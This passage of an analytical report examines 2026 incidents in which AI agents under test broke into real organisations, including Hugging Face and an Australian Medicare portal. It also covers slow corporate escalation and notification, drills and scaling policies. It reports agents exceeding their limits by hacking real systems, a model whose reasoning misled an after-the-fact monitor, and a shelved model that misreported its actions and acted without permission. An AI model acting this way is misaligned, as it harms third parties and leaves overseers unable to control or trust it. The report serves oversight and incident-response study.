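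OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

The response to the next alarm, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was better but still slow. Nearly five hours later, agents were still gaining control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed the accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. A live drill could also reveal this problem if organisers asked staff to list every running copy before withdrawing the model.

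OpenAI also connected its own agents to the Hugging Face incident partly by luck. Hugging Face's announcement had not prompted it to check whether its agents were responsible, and the investigation that found the connection began with a separate internal alarm. A developer could make this check routine by searching its own records whenever an unidentified AI system attacks someone.

### A month to send an email

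While searching for other victims, OpenAI found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about government spending on medicines in June. The agent retrieved internal files and credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records.

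OpenAI learned of the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The first 54 days of that delay were a failure of detection, but OpenAI then knew about the breach for 30 days before telling anyone in the government.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that people at OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical staff to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon accepted that the response was "not good enough".

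The lawyer in the biology company's exercise would probably give the first reason, which has some merit because OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and a hundred vague warnings would waste a lot of people's time. But OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the portal stayed online for another 34 days, until 15 September. Anyone else could have found the same weakness in that time. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

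The email itself travelled slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs its path from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, and what followed took nine days:

- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.** The email arrives at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
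- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.** Security staff find it in their daily check of the mailbox.
- **15 September.** They confirm the weakness, rate the incident as low in impact, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- **17 September.** The agency briefs the minister's advisers.
- **19 September.** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

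On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. The next day, someone in the minister's office asked him whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He hadn't, because his team had concentrated on checking and fixing the weakness. That was a sensible priority for a security team, but it meant the government's own AI specialists heard nothing for nine days.

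Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that he complained OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that he set up a taskforce to examine whether the government's own processes were adequate.

Both organisations had a channel for security warnings, but the warning still arrived late and went to the wrong people. A developer can test its channel with little effort by sending a message marked as a drill to every address in its emergency plan and timing the replies. A government can check how long a message to its public mailbox takes to reach a minister.

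A reporting deadline helps only if it's clear when the period begins. On 18 September, an aide in the minister's office cited news reports that OpenAI would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August. But a company that decides for itself when an incident is ready could meet the target and still keep a victim waiting for a month.

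### Breaches that nobody had noticed

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the search began, identified the three incidents on Friday 24 July, and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. It reached two of them before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

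The immediate cause was that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, realised that the environments had a live internet connection. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. It acknowledges that checking the connections before each test and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

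In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and set criteria that teams had to meet before they returned to their normal jobs. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which in STPA's terms means that Anthropic had drawn the system boundary too narrowly.

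The first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting records for outside investigators, Anthropic found a set of test runs it had overlooked. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

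The organisations Anthropic reached in July could start repairing their systems at once, without knowing why the model had attacked them. So although these corrections might seem to support OpenAI's instinct to wait for the facts, an early notice only has to cover what happened and which systems it affected, and the explanation can follow.

It is unclear whether Anthropic missed warnings as OpenAI did. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked the company whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, who was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and what its rules were for escalating incidents to its leaders. He complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic's reply had not fully answered these questions.

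### Foreseen in print, but not known to be rehearsed

Earlier publications had described much of this. Koessler and Schuett's 2023 list of worst cases included a model that "escapes" onto the internet. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario began with a cyberattack by AI agents. OpenAI's decision of 27 June also resembles the delayed shutdown in Mylius's scenario, although OpenAI may have had different reasons.

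The details were harder to foresee. Anthropic says its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. But a company can rehearse for a model reaching the internet without predicting how the model will get there, because it will still have to find someone who can stop the test and a way to warn the victim.

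No public document appears to show that either company had rehearsed for incidents like these. OpenAI did have an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and by early June it had told the Future of Life Institute about its escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Later that month, the on-call staff received an alarm and let the test continue. This is the clearest evidence so far that a company can have the emergency response measures that a survey lists and still make the wrong decision.

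The closest thing to a rehearsal on record is the US government's 2024 tabletop exercise on sharing information about AI incidents. OpenAI took part, but two years later it notified Australia by emailing a public mailbox. The people who sent the email may not have been told of any lessons about whom to contact, or those lessons may have covered only American agencies.

Nobody can know whether rehearsing would have improved the company's response. A drill might have led the on-call staff to stop the test on 27 June. But if the drill had covered an obvious emergency, such as a stolen model, it might have taught them nothing about handling an ambiguous alarm.

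### How much outsiders have verified

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to study how about 1,200 agents had behaved and cooperated. They said that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

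But one of the three, Greenblatt (2026), notes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. All three early warnings came before that period and OpenAI's response came after it, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's own report for the organisational failures, though a company has little reason to invent embarrassing details about itself.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially lasts eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The investigators could therefore ask employees what they noticed and whom they told, which Casar had tried to find out by letter.

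The Australian documents are better evidence on notification than either company's report, because officials wrote them during the incident and parliament later obtained them. They cover the government's side much more fully than OpenAI's side, so they don't show what happened inside the company between 12 August and 10 September.

There are also too few cases to compare companies. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic look worse partly because they searched their records and published what they found. A developer that has never searched may have had breaches it doesn't know about. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

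### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies have since changed how they respond to incidents, though some of the changes are still promises:

| What went wrong | New procedure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| On-call staff at OpenAI let a suspicious test continue | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false | OpenAI lists it among changes made |
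| Several OpenAI teams each knew part of the story | Certain behaviours trigger escalation according to severity, and the plan names the teams that must take part | In development |
| OpenAI's plan left the right to make some decisions unclear | The plan says who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart | Promised |
| OpenAI waited for more facts before it told Australia | It notifies those affected immediately and sends updates | In use, according to OpenAI |
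| Anthropic mostly checked samples of its tests afterwards | A monitor blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person | In use |
| Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other | Outside testers check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and monitor each run | Anthropic has asked testers to commit to it |

The new 30-minute rule is the most important change for escalation because it requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

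How well alarms work depends greatly on what staff count as a false alarm. The responders on 27 June knew that agents in a hacking test had caused the alarm, and they could have closed it as explained. People who see many alarms may also learn to dismiss them. Anthropic found this in a related area, automated warnings about faulty training tasks. Human reviewers wrongly rejected some of the warnings, so those tasks stayed in use too long.

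Both companies tested their new monitors on the old incidents, much as Gomez and colleagues replayed past cases. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But its monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the incident that most worried Anthropic, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

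These replays tested the software but not the people who have to respond to its alarms. To include them, OpenAI could send the 27 June alarm to its on-call team at 3 a.m., without saying how the incident ended, and see whether anyone paused the test. Neither company appears to have promised such an exercise.

Some early evidence suggests that notification has improved. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had recently alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, because an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The company is also searching its tests back to November 2025 for further breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Two days is much faster than 84, but OpenAI sent that warning about a week before it had to answer to parliament,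 when everyone involved had reason to be quick.

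## Using the results in deployment and scaling decisions

A company can learn from an exercise that its staff would be slow to stop a dangerous test, and then start the next test anyway. Koessler and Schuett want AI companies to set up structures and processes so that the results of risk assessments "actually have a bearing on decisions". None of the ten techniques they selected has a fixed trigger, so each company has to determine which decisions must wait for which results.

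### How developers decide now

Most decisions about releasing a model depend on capability tests. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI's leaders decide on the safeguards after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

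Google DeepMind's approach is similar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes tying each capability threshold to a score on a set of test tasks. Forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold give the company time to prepare safeguards.

Thresholds are harder to apply when a model comes close to one. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model couldn't, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

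The results of scenario analyses, reverse stress tests and exercises could affect five kinds of decision at the biology company:

| Decision | What the company learns | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Where to set a capability threshold | Customers with some laboratory training need less help than the biology test assumes | It lowers the score at which stronger safeguards begin |
| How large to make a safeguard | In the price war, requests double while the reviewers' budget shrinks | It hires more reviewers or protects their budget |
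| Whether a safety case holds | The case assumes that reviewers read every doubtful request, and in launch week they don't | It fixes the problem or stops relying on the case |
| When to release a model | Nobody can withdraw the model quickly enough | It sells only to vetted laboratories at first |
| When to stop and resume | Managers would restart the model after a test too small to show that the filter works | It sets the size of the test in advance |

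Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose stress tests for safety cases. Once safeguards are in place, the developer would write a detailed argument that they are sufficient, identify the argument's key assumptions and have a red team attack those assumptions. Real attackers may try harder than employees, so the red team would get advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. These tests look for technical flaws, but a company could use the same method to test its assumption that somebody will answer an alarm on a Sunday.

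Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A scenario such as the price war can change that context even if the model stays the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also calls for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, so the biology company would need to make that argument before it trained its next model.

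### What an AI developer could hold in reserve

A stress test can change how much capital a bank has to hold. Suppose a regulator expects a bank's capital to stay at or above 4% of its risk-weighted assets, as the FSA did in 2009, and a stress scenario would lower that ratio by 5 percentage points. The bank then needs a ratio of at least 9% before the stress. If a harsher scenario would lower it by 7 points, the bank needs at least 11%. Managers can dispute the scenario, but once they accept it, it determines how much capital the bank needs.

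The biology company could work out how large its review team should be the same way. In the price war, it receives 3,000 doubtful requests a day, and budget cuts reduce the team's capacity by 40%. To keep up after the cuts, the team would need to start with capacity for 5,000 requests a day, compared with 2,000 now. If the company protected the reviewers' budget instead, capacity for 3,000 would be enough.

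Nagaraj and Lee's point that AI agents have no equivalent of capital still applies to irreversible harm, because spare reviewers can prevent harm but can't absorb it the way capital absorbs a loss. A developer could set money aside to compensate the victims of an outbreak, but couldn't reverse the harm to them.

The closest equivalent to capital may be spare time, the difference between how long a scenario takes to do its damage and how long the company takes to stop it. If the damage takes 4 hours and the company can withdraw its model in 1, it has 3 hours to spare for delays such as indecision, a call to the wrong person or an expired password. A lead over rivals gives a company spare time on a longer scale, since a company that is six months ahead can spend two of those months on repairs. But a lead is less dependable than capital, because it shrinks whenever a rival improves.

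A developer should not delay a launch for every weakness that an exercise reveals, because the launch team would then want easier exercises. It could instead require managers to respond to each finding, and delay the launch only if a specific later test shows that they haven't fixed the problem.

### A switch that takes nine hours

Suppose the biology company holds a live drill with its current model shortly before it launches a more capable one. In the scenario, somebody posts a way around the filter at 1 a.m. on a Sunday. It works in every subject, so turning off the biology features isn't enough. Within 4 hours, so many people have saved dangerous answers that withdrawing the model no longer helps. In the drill, staff take 9 hours to restrict the model worldwide. These figures, like the repairs in the last column, are invented:

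| Step | Time in the drill | Time after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem and reach the duty manager | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Get the chief executive's permission | 2 hours 30 minutes | None, because the duty manager can decide |
| Restrict the company's own service | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Get partner companies to restrict theirs | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 9 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |

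The remedy is a faster switch, which requires more than better technology. Even if the last two steps took no time, the company would still need 5 hours 30 minutes. The company also has to send the alarm straight to the duty manager and let him act without the chief executive. But he will sometimes restrict the model for no good reason, and hospital laboratories will then lose access to it.

A narrower release would slow the damage. If the company sold the new model only to 40 vetted laboratories, through its own service and with a daily limit on each account, the same trick might take 24 hours to do as much harm. Staff could restrict the model in 6 hours because they would have no partner companies to contact. The company could start with this narrower release immediately, but it would give up most of the launch revenue.

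The company could also delay the launch, but this avoids the risk from the new model only while the delay lasts. If managers wait six weeks without changing who can give the order, the company will still need 9 hours. The best choice is probably to start with the vetted laboratories and repair the switch before selling to anyone else.

The company could make that choice a rule by committing not to sell the model more widely until staff have restricted it worldwide in under 2 hours, in an unannounced drill outside office hours. The limit is half of the scenario's 4 hours because that figure is an estimate and staff may be slower in a real emergency. The company should require three passes in a row, because a single pass would be weak evidence. Staff who would miss the limit 30% of the time would still pass one drill 70% of the time, but would pass three in a row only about 34% of the time.

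Somebody will eventually ask for an exception, perhaps for a good reason, such as hospitals needing the new model during an outbreak. If the rule allows no exceptions, managers may find an informal way around it. The chief executive could therefore request a waiver, but only the board's risk committee could grant it, after reading the safety officer's written opinion. The waiver would name the safeguard that covers the gap and expire after 14 days. Each model could receive only one waiver, so that the committee couldn't suspend the rule indefinitely by renewing it. The safety officer could stop the release at any time without asking the committee.

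### What drove the decisions of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 about when to train, use or release their models. The public record gives at least some indication of what drove most of them:

| Decision | Scenario, test result or incident |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Scenario |
| OpenAI suspends internal access to a long-running model, reported in July | Incidents during internal use |
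| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Incident, and early evidence of a model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | Incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Test results |
| OpenAI proposes safety cases before training, September | Probably incidents |
| Anthropic delays the start of training for new models by six weeks | Unclear, though Anthropic says it wasn't an incident |

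The only decision clearly based on a scenario was one company's choice to loosen its rules. The companies may have used other scenarios in private, but their known cases of restraint mostly came after a bad test result or an actual incident.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omitted that commitment. Anthropic explained the change with a scenario in which one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged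 that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A fuller scenario analysis would also have considered how rivals and governments might respond to a pause. GovAI's analysts describe another possibility, in which a pause credibly signals that the danger is serious and prompts others to act together. Neither scenario is obviously wrong, so a company that plans for only one is relying on a forecast.

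Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. Its main measure of "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
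- **All relevant competitors have strong safeguards.** It will delay until its own are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

Each promise depends on clear or strong evidence about rivals, which Anthropic expects it will often lack. Without it, neither promise requires a delay, though Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July and still included an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

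In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the threats, test results and safeguards, estimates the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on development and deployment. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

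A Risk Report could include the result of the biology company's drill, since it can cover any factor relevant to the analysis. But Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to require a drill, and it doesn't tie the reports to individual releases. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. A Risk Report may therefore explain a decision the company has already made.

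Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request a review in other cases. Anthropic also promises to record when its safeguards differed from those it had described, which would help later readers check whether it had fixed a slow switch.

### OpenAI's pauses and shelved release

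OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees using a model built for long tasks saw it fail in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. A scenario exercise could also supply new tests, before a model fails in use.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and, separately, to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Either could have justified a pause under OpenAI's own rules or as simple caution, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused for only one of them.

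Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Staff resumed other work one workload at a time, after assessing each and moving it to a more secure environment where necessary. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

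OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller training runs, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run. It named the evidence it wanted but doesn't appear to have published the standard that evidence had to meet. Without a published standard, a company can decide that the evidence is good enough when the delay becomes too expensive.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. About a week later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with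 tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

This is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented it as an ordinary product decision, on the grounds that users would not have liked the model. OpenAI also planned to train the same underlying model further, so it gave up one version rather than the whole project. Tests may be less likely to stop a release when the model is dangerous but pleasant to use, or when the company has no other model to sell.

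### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

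According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the process would work as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
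3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause all affected training.

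The dissent report could include a reverse stress test. thezvi groups the report with pre-mortems, in which people assume that a project has failed and ask why. A dissenter could assume that an agent escaped and nobody stopped it for a day, then look for causes in management as well as the software. But the published descriptions focus on flaws in the case, so a dissenter could write only about the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the model runs.

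Three vetoes improve on one only to the extent that their holders think differently. Suppose each leader has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous run. At least one will stop it about 94% of the time if they decide independently, but only 60% of the time if all three always reach the same conclusion. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power doesn't rest with one level of management.

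The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposal covers training but not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) fills part of that gap. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, but OpenAI doesn't describe the group's involvement as automatic.

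OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders test some of the claims behind its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining claims about the models, such as the claim that training gave them no incentive to subvert their safeguards. These claims don't cover the managers who would have to act on a warning. thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

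### Whether the rules should bind

A binding rule is most useful when managers have a strong reason to ignore it. Before the drill, the biology company's managers can agree on a 2-hour limit without knowing whom it will hurt. If staff take 2 hours 20 minutes in a drill a week before the launch, with contracts already signed, the managers will be tempted to call that close enough.

A public pledge makes it more damaging for a developer to give in to pressure. GovAI's analysts think that Anthropic's old commitment to pause raised the reputational damage it would suffer from deploying an unsafe model, and that dropping the commitment makes such a deployment more likely. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*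 reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

The old pledge was less binding than many people believed, because a footnote in its later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI's analysts think the company had three realistic options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the footnote, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last, because the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.

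Burdensome rules can also distort the tests that trigger them. Anthropic gave this as another reason for the change, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to pause. The biology company would face the same temptation if it could choose a quiet day for its retest. Unannounced drills reduce this problem when testing a switch, but nobody has an equally simple remedy for a disputed capability test.

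False alarms make strict rules harder to keep. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It will stop 14 of every 100 models, and about two-thirds of those stops will be unnecessary because 9 or 10 of the models are safe. Managers may put up with this if each stop lasts an hour, but they will soon want to weaken the test if each lasts six weeks. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms keeps the delay from most mistakes short.

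The objection that rivals won't stop is much stronger against long pauses than against minor precautions. A rival could gain a great deal from a six-month halt in training, but it gains very little if the biology company spends three weeks repairing its switch while selling to vetted laboratories. Anthropic's scenario is therefore a better reason to make long pauses conditional than to avoid firm rules altogether.

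OpenAI paused some frontier AI training in August 2026 even though it had made no firm pledge to do so. Altman linked the pause to a commitment to step in when a model's capabilities outpace the company's ability to make it safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. That wording let OpenAI judge when to act, and by the time it paused, its agents had already attacked another company. A firm rule might have forced an earlier pause, but also more unnecessary ones.

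Developers could accept stricter rules more easily if their rivals accepted them too. In a proposal reported on 1 December, OpenAI called for shared thresholds. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass the next threshold. OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Mengesha's registry of "if-then" plans could give a public authority some information about the standards other developers apply.

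OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Until someone can check them, a developer could stay below a shared threshold by measuring its models differently.
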